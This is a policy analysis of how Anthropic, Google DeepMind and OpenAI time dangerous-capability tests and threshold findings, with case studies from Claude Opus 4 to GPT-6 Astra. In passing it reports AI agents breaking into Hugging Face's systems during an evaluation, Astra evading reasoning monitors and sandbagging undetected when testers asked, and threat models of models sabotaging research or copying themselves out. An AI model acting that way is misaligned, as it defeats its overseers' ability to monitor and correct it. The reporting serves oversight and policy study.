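Anthropic also now promised to check its models "routinely". *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* objected that a commitment to a full assessment at least every six months would be stronger. This objection is strongest for the compute trigger, because the policy sets no date for the preliminary tests needed to learn that effective compute has risen fourfold, whereas anyone can see from a calendar that six months have passed. The older wording was also unclear to a reader commenting on *Anthropic reflections on our Responsible Scaling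 Policy*, who asked whether the three-month rule applied during training or only afterwards.

In other respects the 2024 version made delay harder. Anthropic said that testing and the decision should "ideally" finish within about a month of a model becoming notably more capable. "Ideally" leaves room for delay, but the target covers the decision as well as the testing, and a company can stall a decision as easily as a test. Anthropic also promised to commission an outside review of its procedural compliance about once a year, which would give outsiders a reason to check the dates.

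Anthropic also shifted the burden of proof. In 2023, stronger safeguards were required only if a model reached a preset score. From October 2024, Anthropic had to make a case that a model was far enough below the threshold or treat the model as having crossed it, as it did with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. This is much closer to the full-obligation default, under which an ambiguous result doesn't release the developer from any obligations. The weakness is that the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the case is good enough, and they no longer have a preset score to judge it by.

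Anthropic kept both triggers and the one-month target in version 2.2, which took effect in May 2025. The changes it lists for version 2.1, two months earlier, concern thresholds, not the timing of tests.

### Google DeepMind drops the figures

The second version of Google DeepMind's framework, from February 2025, dropped numerical intervals. The company now intended to test its most powerful models regularly, along with any model that seemed to represent an exceptional jump in capability. Its announcement, *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), presented the revision mainly as a way to strengthen security.

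| Version | Compute interval | Time interval | Safety buffer | Reason given for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0, September 2023 | 4x, including mid-training | 3 months | 6x | First version |
| Anthropic 2.0, October 2024 | 4x since the last full assessment | 6 months of accumulated improvements | No figure; informal forecasts | Frequent tests crowded out thorough ones; buffers too hard to predict |
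| Anthropic 2.1 and 2.2, March and May 2025 | As in 2.0 | As in 2.0 | As in 2.0 | Changes were to other clauses |
| Google DeepMind 1.0, May 2024 | "Aiming" for 6x | "Aiming" for 3 months of fine-tuning | At least 6x or 3 months | First version |
| Google DeepMind 2.0, February 2025 | No figure | No figure | Alert threshold, no figure | Announcement focused on security |

Google DeepMind kept the early-warning idea but called the warning levels alert thresholds, with a response plan for any model that reached one. The original early-warning tests were meant to flag a model that might reach a critical level before the next round of testing. Unless outsiders know when the next round is, they can't tell whether the buffer between an alert and the critical level leaves enough time to act.

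Google may well have tested more often after February 2025 than its old schedule required, since it was releasing new models every few months. But once it dropped that schedule, outsiders had no deadline by which to judge a test late.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro and the missing model card

The next dispute was about Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google released the model on 25 March 2025, labelled "experimental", and within days opened it to users of the free version of its Gemini app. It published a model card (the customary summary of a model's tests and limitations) on 16 April, 22 days after the release. The first card was short and had little on dangerous capabilities. Fuller documentation came later.

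Google explained that an experimental release is a way to gather feedback before a full launch. It said it had already tested the model for safety and would publish the card once the model was generally available.

In August 2025 sixty UK parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking the commitments it had made at the Seoul summit. They asked the company to treat a model as deployed as soon as the public can use it, to say when it would publish future safety reports, and to name the government agencies and other outside groups that had tested each model. Google replied that it was keeping its public commitments and that Gemini 2.5 had gone through rigorous checks, including some by the UK AI Security Institute.

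Both accounts of the testing can be true. A late report doesn't show that the test was late, and the letter's main complaint was about what Google had published and when. But for those 22 days, the public had only Google's word that it had tested the model.

The label mattered more than the number of days, because if reporting duties begin at "general availability", a company can put a model in front of millions of people and still maintain that no report is due yet. Google may have had good product reasons for calling the release experimental, and no public evidence suggests it did so to postpone a report. But it had the opportunity, and the parliamentarians' definition would have removed that opportunity, because outsiders can easily see whether the public has access to a model.

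Google's later technical report on the Gemini 2.5 models made the missing information look more important. Google found that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the alert threshold for help with cyberattacks, but not the critical level itself. The company planned to test for cyber capabilities more often and to speed up its work on safeguards. Assuming the tests were sound, the alert worked as an early warning. Google updated the model several times that spring, so the March version might not have reached the alert threshold, but users in March could not have known whether it was close to the critical level.

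### Models that never leave the building

Even if Google had published everything on 25 March, its staff could already have been using the model for weeks or months. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025) criticizes safety policies that focus on testing before public release, including those of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It includes METR's own past work in the same pattern.

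METR argues that a powerful AI model can endanger the public while it is still inside the company. Thieves could steal the weights, employees could misuse the model, or the model could pursue goals nobody intended, for example by sabotaging research or copying itself to outside hardware. A test just before release comes too late for all of these, though testing before sale makes sense for cars and toys, which mainly endanger the people who buy them. Theft is the hardest to undo, since a company can withdraw a model from use but remains exposed to theft for as long as it holds the weights. METR still wants tests before release, but it also asks developers to test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use at the latest, and to forecast them before training.

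For Heron, that would move the tests from May and June to the end of April, before most staff get access. The model would be less finished then, and the result would probably be less informative. A company could reduce this problem by running a quick test with a generous safety buffer in April and a thorough one in June.

METR's criticism fits practice at the time better than it fits the original schedules, which on paper already dealt with much of the problem METR raised. A rule based on effective compute applies to a model whether or not anyone plans to sell it. Anthropic promised to test models in the middle of training, and would have logged and monitored its own employees' use of any model at the next safety level. Google DeepMind also tied its tests to compute, and one of its higher tiers of safeguards included monitoring of large internal deployments. Once a company loosens its fixed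 intervals, the release date becomes the only testing deadline that outsiders can observe, which leaves no observable deadline for models used only inside the company.

Both companies have since added internal use of models to their frameworks, but the provisions depend on the companies' own judgement. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced its testing schedule with periodic Risk Reports, due every three to six months according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research centre GovAI. The reports cover every publicly deployed model, but they cover an internal model only if Anthropic determines that it could pose significant risks beyond those of the public ones. In the July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic does recognise the danger that METR described, saying it expects the near-term risk of sabotage by AI systems to be greatest where AI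 companies rely heavily on them for their own work.

Since September 2025, Google DeepMind has extended its safety reviews to large internal deployments of models that reach its advanced thresholds for AI research. The latest revision, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, adds a lower tier of "Tracked Capability Levels". These trigger an assessment once a risk becomes significant but before a model reaches a critical level, which gives staff more time to prepare.

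Under either framework, a company has to examine an internal model before it can know that the model needs closer examination. If Heron's developer followed Anthropic's rule, its managers could leave Heron out of a report by concluding in May that it added no significant risk. They would base that conclusion on whatever tests they had chosen to run by then.

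## Safeguards applied without a finding: Claude Opus 4 to GPT-6 Astra

In May 2025 Anthropic applied a higher level of safeguards to Claude Opus 4 without having found that the model had crossed the threshold. OpenAI did the same with ChatGPT agent that July, with GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 and with GPT-6 Astra in August 2026. A formal finding soon followed only for Astra, 25 days after OpenAI first said it couldn't rule out that the model had crossed the threshold.

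A company that applies safeguards without waiting for proof that a model has crossed the threshold has less to gain from a late finding. How much less depends on which safeguards it applies and how early it admits that it is unsure.

### Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). All its earlier models had been at ASL-2. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 protections* (2025), the ASL-3 Security Standard makes a model's weights harder to steal, and the ASL-3 Deployment Standard limits misuse, especially for making chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Crouse (2025), in *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*, highlights a filter and a limit on outbound network traffic, which makes it harder for a thief to copy the full set of weights.

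Anthropic's evaluators had found that Claude Opus 4 might be able to help novices build biological weapons, but they hadn't established that it could. A spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that the company had not ruled out that ASL-2 was enough. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 under ASL-2 on the same day as Opus 4, so it had not simply raised the level for every new model.

Anthropic's 2024 policy required this precaution. Because the company could not show that Opus 4 was far enough below the threshold, it had to apply the ASL-3 safeguards even if no one ever determined whether the model had crossed it.

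OpenAI had no equivalent rule. The second version of its *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. Each category has a "High" threshold, for models that would make existing routes to severe harm significantly more dangerous, and a "Critical" threshold, for models that would open new ones. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat.

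ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out long tasks on a computer, came out on 17 July 2025. It was the first launch that OpenAI treated as High in biology. The company said that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but had chosen a precautionary approach. Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent*, an issue of a newsletter on AI policy, has the main results:

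- On a set of ten hard biology questions, the agent got four right, against an average of 1.5 for OpenAI's earlier model o3.
- In a test of acquiring a pathogen, it avoided an error that had usually defeated earlier models.
- On other benchmarks it did about as well as o3.
- Experts saw substantial potential for it to help users, particularly those who already had laboratory experience.

The last result is the most worrying, but it doesn't directly address the threshold, which concerns novices. A model could save a trained biologist days of work without enabling a beginner to do the lab work. On this evidence, the uncertainty looks genuine.

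OpenAI responded by sending every prompt about biology to a stricter check. The UK AI Security Institute, which had early access, found seven "universal" attacks, which get around the safeguards across many different requests. OpenAI fixed all seven before release. If OpenAI had waited for proof of a dangerous capability before building the safeguards, the institute would have had no safeguards to test, and customers might have found the gaps first.

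### Biology, almost fourteen months later

OpenAI has still not clearly answered the question it left open in July 2025. In the dangerous capabilities chapter of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (3 September 2026), OpenAI first says that Astra reaches High in biology. A few paragraphs later, it says only that the model should be "precautionarily treated as High". OpenAI ran four tests with novices in mind, and for each it chose in advance a score that would indicate High capability.

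| Test | Score suggesting High | Astra | Astra, counting refusals as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting, with images | 31% | 55.78% | 63.11% |
| Errors in published laboratory protocols | 54% | 41.36% | 45.37% |
| Tacit laboratory knowledge | 80% | 63.33% | 90.00% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% | 48.44% | 63.46% |

Astra exceeded the line on three of the four tests, although OpenAI thinks two of those three may have become too easy to be informative. The tacit knowledge result depends entirely on how testers score refusals. Astra declined to answer many of the questions, and counting each refusal as wrong would have produced a reassuring 63%. OpenAI counts refusals as correct, which probably overstates what the model knows but prevents safety training from hiding a dangerous capability.

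OpenAI says that laboratory studies with human participants may still change its conclusion. Because the safeguards are already in place, a study that confirmed High capability would impose nothing new, while a reassuring one could let the company remove them. OpenAI therefore has no reason to delay such a study, but it does have a reason to prefer one that is likely to reassure. The full-obligation default creates the same pressure towards weak tests.

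The open question makes little practical difference to users, because OpenAI applies the High safeguards either way. But governments can't tell from "treated as High" whether a widely available product can help a beginner make a biological weapon, which the threshold was meant to establish.

### High in cybersecurity

A model reaches High in cybersecurity if it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automate the discovery and use of flaws that matter in practice. In late 2025 OpenAI said it was planning and evaluating as though each new model could reach High. It still concluded that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was "very capable" in cybersecurity but below High, and OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5.2 System Card* gives the same assessment of the next coding model, GPT-5.2-Codex.

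GPT-5.3-Codex followed on 5 February 2026. This time OpenAI said it lacked definitive evidence that the model reached High but could not rule it out, so it activated the associated safeguards. It listed these as safety training, automated monitoring, vetting of users who wanted the advanced capabilities, and enforcement based on threat intelligence. OpenAI later faced a complaint under California law that it had launched the model without a safeguard its own framework required.

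Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, posted that GPT-5.3-Codex was "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity" (Fortune, 2026). Anyone who read only his post would have thought that OpenAI had made a finding, but according to the system card it had not.

The tests may have been too easy to support a firmer answer. OpenAI judged High capability with internal hacking puzzles and a benchmark of known software flaws, and by September it had retired both because new models scored too well on them. Karnofsky had warned that easy tests are good for showing that weak models lack a dangerous capability but poor for showing that strong models have it. The threshold's wording also makes a firm answer harder to reach. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a 2025 critique, calls the High cyber threshold vague and points out that AI could make human attackers far more effective before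 it automates anything.

OpenAI became more definite about cybersecurity than about biology. By August 2026 it described GPT-5.6 Sol, the model before Astra, as assessed at the High threshold, so the doubt about cybersecurity had lasted about six months at most.

### Why "Critical" affects training

Most of the obligations for a High model begin at release, though some apply earlier. OpenAI must have suitable security controls while it develops the model, and a model that is High in cybersecurity also needs protection against misaligned behaviour (the model acting against its developer's or users' wishes) before large-scale use inside the company. But a developer that discovers a High capability shortly before launch can meet most of its obligations by postponing the launch.

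A Critical model needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to sell it. In its table of thresholds, the company also promises to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The 2025 framework lists detailed security practices for High models but none for Critical ones, so as written, it would require OpenAI to stop development at the first Critical finding.

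This makes an early finding much more expensive. Suppose Heron's developer has made the same promise and needs eight weeks to specify and build Critical safeguards. If it finds in February that Heron has crossed the threshold, training stops for eight weeks and the launch slips from September to November, which costs $120 million at $15 million a week in missed sales. If it finds this in May, after training has ended, the safeguards can be ready in July and Heron can still launch in September.

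A halt removes the usual advantage of testing early, because nobody can work on the product while the safeguards are being built. The rule with the strictest consequence therefore gives developers the strongest reason to delay testing.

OpenAI's framework offers some protection against delayed evaluations. The company will start work on safeguards if a model "appears likely" to cross a threshold, even without a formal determination. It also extends its extra development safeguards to models it forecasts will reach Critical. If its forecasts suggest that a model could be dangerous before release, it will choose a checkpoint to test during development. All of these commitments depend on OpenAI's own forecasts, and the framework sets no deadline for making those forecasts.

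The determination has no deadline either. Evaluation results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, which can conclude that a model has crossed a threshold, conclude that it hasn't, or ask for deeper research. The framework doesn't list the option of treating a threshold as crossed without deciding, although OpenAI had used it at two launches by the time Astra arrived. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members, makes the final decision and can act without the group. A board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. Asking for more research is a reasonable response to an unclear score, and the group could keep doing so indefinitely.

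### Astra between July and September 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI says Astra was not involved, but the incident matters for the timeline because OpenAI restricted its research before announcing anything about Astra's capabilities.

OpenAI made its statement about Astra a few weeks later, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, dated 7 August 2026. The night before, it had concluded from expert assessments and the previous few days' evaluations that it could not rule out Critical capability.

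| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| After the July incident | Stopped research runs in which frontier models could execute code or reach the internet, then restored them one by one | Hugging Face incident |
| After the July incident | Paused some frontier training for two weeks, including some of Astra's | Hugging Face incident |
| 7 August | Said it could not rule out Critical; paused Astra work that fell short of stricter controls | Astra's test results |
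| 18 August | Reported that many research workloads and its largest planned training run were still on hold | Both |
| 28 August | Restarted the large training run | New safety requirements in place |
| 1 September | Designated Astra as Critical | Further tests |
| 3 September | Began the rollout | Safeguards judged sufficient |

The first statement led OpenAI to isolate Astra's test environments, restrict the model's network access and tools, and strengthen the encryption and protection of its weights. OpenAI also arranged for government agencies and selected safety organizations to test the model.

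The effect of the 7 August finding is clearest in monitoring. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company had not previously monitored every training run and every use of its models with tools. Its new system became compulsory for all tool-using reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and all tool-using evaluations of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. After 7 August, it covered every use of Astra with tools, whatever the purpose. According to OpenAI, monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored, so a workload that costs $10 million to run costs about $12 million with monitoring.

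Part of Astra's training stopped for two weeks because other models had misbehaved, and the capability threshold had little to do with it. OpenAI says in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the pause came after the Hugging Face incident and gave it time to harden its training systems. A reader could mistake the pause for a consequence of the Critical warning, because OpenAI's 18 August announcement gave both the incident and Astra's results as reasons for slowing down.

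### What waited for the designation

By 1 September, the formal label made little difference to how OpenAI was developing Astra. The main things left to settle were the finding itself, whether the safeguards were good enough for release, and the terms of customer access.

OpenAI had gathered much stronger evidence by then. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. The company suspected that the model had seen some of the flaws in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw, then recalled a different one and used that instead. OpenAI therefore built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws that had become known between June and August. While working on these, Astra found and used two more flaws that were previously unknown.

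For the hardest tests, OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal, source code and common research tools, and supervised it without offering technical ideas. Astra broke out of a widely used browser's protections after 29 hours. The experts later noticed that their copy of the browser lacked some of the defences in the public release, and asked Astra to adapt its attack to the official version, which took another 12 hours. On a hardened operating system, Astra went from an ordinary user account to full control within 12 hours.

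These results fit the definition of Critical fairly well. A model qualifies if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws, of every severity, in many hardened real-world critical systems without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a novel attack on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal.

The outside evidence was less decisive. Irregular, a security company, tested Astra on 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. Astra solved 86 of them, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But according to OpenAI's system card, Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that most of the medium and hard challenges remained unsolved, and that neither model solved any in the top tier. An analyst who wanted to stop short of Critical could have pointed to the words "many hardened" in the definition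 and asked for another month of tests. OpenAI could also have launched Astra as "treated as Critical", as it had done with High, but it made a firm finding instead.

The 25 days may have been necessary. The browser test took only 41 hours in total, but building a new benchmark, checking the attacks by hand and bringing in outside testers could easily have filled the rest, and some of the flaws in the new benchmark became public only in August. OpenAI says it was gathering evidence while it strengthened and tested the safeguards. Nothing public suggests that it held the finding back.

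The order of events still suited OpenAI. It restarted its largest training run, which was for future versions of Astra, four days before the designation. It announced the designation in the same post that declared the safeguards ready for release. By then, a Critical finding no longer blocked anything the company wanted to do. The same sequence would occur at a company that finished its safeguards and tests at about the same time, so we can't tell from the dates whether OpenAI was being diligent or strategic.

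The public had little time to react. On 1 September OpenAI said the general version was coming soon but declined to give a date, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). The rollout began two days later.

OpenAI did restrict the release. It first gave only a small group of testers access to Astra's advanced cyber capabilities, and planned to extend access to vetted defenders later. In OpenAI's tests, with the ordinary safeguards on, the model completed 2.4% of requests for working demonstrations of an attack, compared with 92% under the settings for those defenders. Automated monitors can also stop a task that looks unauthorized, and OpenAI warned that they would sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

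### Did earlier evidence point to Critical?

OpenAI based its August warning on expert judgement and tests of Astra, and did not cite the Hugging Face incident as evidence of what Astra could do. That seems right in a limited sense, because a break-in by other models provides little direct evidence of Astra's capabilities.

The incident does bear on the forecast, because agents that OpenAI rated below Critical had just compromised a real company's systems during an evaluation, and a more capable model was already in training. The framework extends safeguards to models that OpenAI expects to reach Critical, and July would have been a sensible time to ask whether Astra was one of them. Whether Hugging Face's systems count as a "hardened target" is debatable, and in August OpenAI still rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High.

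OpenAI paused some of Astra's training after the incident, so the model was in training by July. Earlier checkpoints may or may not have shown signs of a Critical result. OpenAI hasn't published when it first forecast one, so outsiders can measure the 25 days between the doubt and the finding, but not the time between any earlier signs and the doubt.

The incident probably reduced the harm that a late forecast could have done, because it led OpenAI to tighten controls on its research independently of the forecast, but developers can't rely on such an incident happening in time.

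### How much precaution removes the reward

The example of Heron's developer can show when leaving the question open still saves money. Suppose its managers can't rule out that the model has crossed the threshold, and they adopt precautions that cost *a* dollars a week until they decide whether it has. As before, the full obligations cost *c* dollars a week and the chance of a crossing is *p*. The example leaves out the developer's own losses from harm and assumes that a finding of "below the threshold" would let the developer drop the precautions.

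Waiting d weeks costs a × d. Deciding now has an expected cost of p × c × d. Waiting pays if:

a < pc

With p at 0.5 and c at $10 million a week, the dividing line is $5 million a week. A developer that spends $4 million a week on precautions gains $8 million by leaving the question open for eight weeks, while one that spends $8 million a week loses $24 million. If stronger evidence raises p to 0.9, the dividing line rises to $9 million a week, and the developer that spends $8 million a week gains $8 million over the same eight weeks.

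Applying safeguards as a precaution therefore eliminates the reward for delaying evaluations only if the developer accepts all of the obligations. If it accepts most but not all of them, the reward can return as the evidence of crossing the threshold gets stronger, which is when a finding matters most.

Anthropic came closest to accepting all the obligations of a finding with Claude Opus 4, because it activated both the deployment and security standards of ASL-3. OpenAI said it was activating the associated safeguards for ChatGPT agent and GPT-5.3-Codex, though the complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex disputes whether it activated all of them.

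Astra is harder to classify because of the promised halt. On 7 August OpenAI paused only the Astra work that didn't meet its new controls, and some training and evaluation continued. The framework's wording allows two explanations. One is that the halt applies only to a model that has been found Critical, in which case 25 days of uncertainty allowed work that an immediate finding would have stopped. The other is that OpenAI's new controls were themselves the Critical standard. The halt lasts only until the company has specified such a standard, so an earlier finding would then have changed very little.

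OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model became Critical, an update that might have settled the point. In May 2026 the company still described the framework as the foundation of its approach to severe risks (OpenAI, 2026). On 18 August it said it would revise the framework, and it appears to have designated Astra under the 2025 version.

A developer also has discretion over how good the safeguards must be. OpenAI requires them to "sufficiently minimize" the risk. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, the same 2025 critique, objected that the company had not said what level of assurance this means, and concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". The objection applies to Astra. One of the model's main safeguards is monitoring of its written reasoning, yet OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra can sometimes evade the internal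 monitors when testers ask it to carry out sabotage. It could also deliberately underperform in an evaluation, undetected, when testers told it to. OpenAI disclosed these results itself and found the model better behaved overall than its predecessor, but the company also decided for itself that the safeguards were sufficient.

Competitors can affect the standard too. A week before ChatGPT agent came out, xAI released its Grok 4 model without publishing any safety information, although one of its advisers said the company had run dangerous-capability evaluations. Under OpenAI's framework, the company may adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable protection. It must first confirm that this has happened, judge that the adjustment won't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change. Its safeguards must also remain more protective than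 the rival's.

The case for precaution is still fairly strong. OpenAI reported "great cost and delays" to its research while it met the new security standards, and it held back parts of Astra's development and release. These are OpenAI's own descriptions, and they cover its response to the incident as well as to the threshold. But a company that only wanted to escape obligations would have been unlikely to declare a doubt that halted much of its work. Applying safeguards to Astra as a precaution removed most of what OpenAI could have gained by postponing the finding.

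Applying safeguards without a finding did not remove the incentive to delay. Once "cannot rule out" is enough to trigger expensive safeguards, a reluctant company will want to postpone that conclusion. Outsiders will find this harder to detect than a delayed test result, because a result has a date, while managers can grow uneasy about a model over several weeks without anyone writing it down. OpenAI says it published its doubt within a day of reaching it, which its framework didn't require.

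OpenAI's monitoring rules treat uncertainty more strictly. When the system raises a highest-priority alert, it pages the safety, security and research teams, who have 30 minutes to show that the alert is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. The Safety Advisory Group has no comparable time limit for deciding whether a model has become Critical.

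## Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research, February to November 2026

On 10 November 2026, nine days before its shares began trading, Anthropic disclosed in a draft prospectus that it had crossed its own threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions of the prospectus and quotes Anthropic's grounds for this conclusion: "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress".

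Five days earlier, METR had estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, and had called it plausible that the company crossed the threshold by 15 July. The determination came almost 17 weeks late if it did, but early if the necessary acceleration had not yet appeared in existing models.

### Two years of progress in one

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July, gives two ways to meet this threshold. One is that Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at competitive cost, which Anthropic takes to mean within a factor of five. Anthropic didn't think Claude Mythos 5.2, released on 9 November, was close to that.

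The other route depends on the pace of progress. Anthropic must "observe or expect" AI capabilities overall to improve at double the baseline rate. It must also be plausible that automated research or engineering, rather than extra staff or computing power, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling. Finally, the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

At double the baseline rate, one year brings as much progress as two years used to, and the gains from those two years multiply. In Anthropic's example, effective compute grows 9-fold in a baseline year (3-fold from extra computing power and 3-fold from better algorithms), so it grows 81-fold (9 × 9) in a year at double the rate. With the company's 2024 estimate of 35-fold growth a year as the baseline, it would grow about 1,200-fold.

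Doubling researchers' productivity is a different and probably much easier target than doubling the pace of progress. The February 2026 wording, about compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one, could be read either way. Anthropic ruled out the productivity reading in April after readers pointed out the ambiguity, and said that this didn't significantly change the policy's substance. But the choice of reading makes a large difference to when the threshold is crossed. According to The Indian Express, staff told METR in interviews and informal polls that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, roughly double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Even if staff greatly overstated these gains, Anthropic would have crossed a productivity threshold well before November.

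By July the definition no longer referred to 2018–2024. The pace must now be double each of two baselines. One is the rate Anthropic would expect without significant AI contributions to research. The other is the fastest rate it has observed without such contributions over at least three generations of models.

The choice of baseline period can decide whether a company has crossed the threshold. For example, an index of AI capability might rise 10 points a year until 2024, 14 points in 2025 because the company has hired well, and 22 points in 2026 with heavy use of AI. The pace in 2026 would be 2.2 times the older rate but only 1.6 times the 2025 rate. The company would have crossed the threshold only if 2025 didn't count, either because the faster period was too short or because AI had already contributed to it. In its August risk report, Anthropic was fairly confident that its speed-up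 in 2025 came from causes other than AI, although it thought AI had since become a key reason that the faster pace continued. If the early part of that speed-up lasted long enough to count, it would raise the pace needed to cross the threshold.

### Why the evidence arrives late

A company can see a faster trend in test scores only after it has finished several models at the new pace. Suppose that it measures progress over the previous twelve months, and that the true pace doubles overnight. After t months, the measured speed-up is:

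1 + t/12

The company would measure a factor of 1.25 after three months, 1.5 after six, and 2 only after a full year. It can get an earlier answer by fitting a separate trend to its newest models, but with so few models, one unusually good or bad result can change the estimate substantially.

Anthropic acknowledged in its prospectus that much of its evidence "is derived from lagging indicators". The word "expect" in the threshold partly addresses this by letting the company act on a forecast before test scores confirm it. But the definition doesn't specify how far ahead Anthropic should look or how confident it must be. A company that looks six months ahead could make the finding six months before one that waits for results, and both could claim to have followed the rule.

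### What version 3.0 removed

Until February 2026, a finding that a model had crossed a threshold for AI research could have placed much heavier obligations on Anthropic. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) publicly committed the company "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that kept the risks acceptable. It set two thresholds for AI research. A model crossed the lower one if it could fully automate entry-level research work, and the higher one if it could dramatically accelerate progress. Crossing the lower threshold required an affirmative case, a document in which Anthropic would identify the most pressing risks from models pursuing goals of their own and explain how it had reduced them.

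On 10 February Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower threshold, but wrote that confidently ruling out a crossing was becoming harder and took more subjective judgement than it liked. It still published a report on the model's potential for sabotage, as it had promised to do for every model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. As with the precautionary activations of 2025, Anthropic did much of the work that a crossing would have required without finding that one had occurred.

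Version 3.0 took effect two weeks later. The current table of thresholds doesn't include one for entry-level research, though Anthropic says it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds. Anthropic also removed its commitment not to proceed without adequate safeguards. It now separates its own plans from more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it can't commit to following alone. Anthropic spelled out in April that it remains free to pause, but the policy no longer requires it to.

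The default for an uncertain result also changed. Under the 2024 policy, uncertainty counted towards a crossing. Under the current version, the company considers the research threshold crossed "if we determine" that one of the two conditions holds, so an uncertain result leaves the company below the threshold.

Anthropic gave several reasons for the rewrite. It had found preset capability levels far more ambiguous than it expected, and a long laboratory trial on biological risk had not helped much because more powerful models were available by the time it finished. Anthropic also said that one company might be unable to achieve the strictest safeguards, and RAND, a US research organization, had described its highest standard of security for model weights as "currently not possible". Anthropic further argued that if a careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the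 weakest protections would set the pace.

The ambiguity is a good reason to improve the tests or widen the safety buffer, but it doesn't by itself justify weaker obligations. The argument about acting alone is stronger, but Anthropic still loosened the consequences of crossing the threshold before it had crossed it. The company said openly that it had chosen to restructure the policy "before we reach these higher levels".

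### What Anthropic must do after crossing

Anthropic's plans for a company at the research threshold are:

- to complete ambitious "moonshot" research projects on security
- to log all critical AI development work and use AI to search the logs for security threats and suspicious behaviour by staff or models, a state it calls "eyes on everything"
- to assess its models' behaviour systematically, including by examining their internal workings
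- to become better at finding holes in its own safeguards than all the outsiders in its bug bounty programme combined
- to publish its progress on all of this, with a review by at least one independent expert

Some of this work began long before the determination. For example, Anthropic had launched the moonshot projects by April. Many of these plans appear in its safety roadmap, and the company describes the roadmap's goals as public targets that it will grade itself on, not hard commitments. Nothing in the list requires Anthropic to stop training or withdraw a model.

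The recommendations for the industry go much further. A developer at this threshold should make a strong argument that even the best-resourced states couldn't use or steal its models to cause a catastrophe, and that its own chief executive couldn't get around the controls. It should also show that nobody has trained dangerous goals into the models, deliberately or by accident, or that the models are otherwise unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own.

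### Risk Reports and their coverage dates

The Risk Report relevant to the July question came out on 14 August, with a coverage date of 15 July. It is 186 pages long and assesses Anthropic's released models and two internal ones.

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi describes Model 2, the more capable of the two models, as intended for internal use only. It scored 62.8% on a test of how well a model could stand in for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. On the company's general capability index, it was only 1.5 points ahead of Mythos 5, or about a month of progress by his estimate. A general index could therefore miss some of the improvement that matters most for this threshold.

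Model 2 finished training in July. Model 3 followed in August or September, and Model 4 in September or October. Someone reading the report at the end of October would have learned about Model 2, but Anthropic had already trained two newer models by then. Reports were three to six months apart, so the next was due between mid-November and mid-February.

Anthropic can publish updates on individual models between reports, under rules it revised in May. These updates might miss a change in pace, which appears only in a comparison of several models. An outside review could also help. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose Anthropic's board, has been able to request one since April, but had not done so for the August report.

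One clear advantage of a coverage date is that anyone who checks the answer later knows which date it applies to. METR could ask whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July and check the answer against data from that time.

### From "very low" risk to a possible crossing

Months earlier, in May, METR had published *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, its assessment of the first Risk Report, from February. Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker model, posed a very low risk of causing catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with that conclusion but thought the evidence in the report was inadequate to establish it.

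Much of the problem was a staff survey, which METR thought had too few participants and answer options that were too coarse. METR also pointed to its own earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR accepted the conclusion mainly because of evidence that had emerged since the model's release, including METR's own evaluations.

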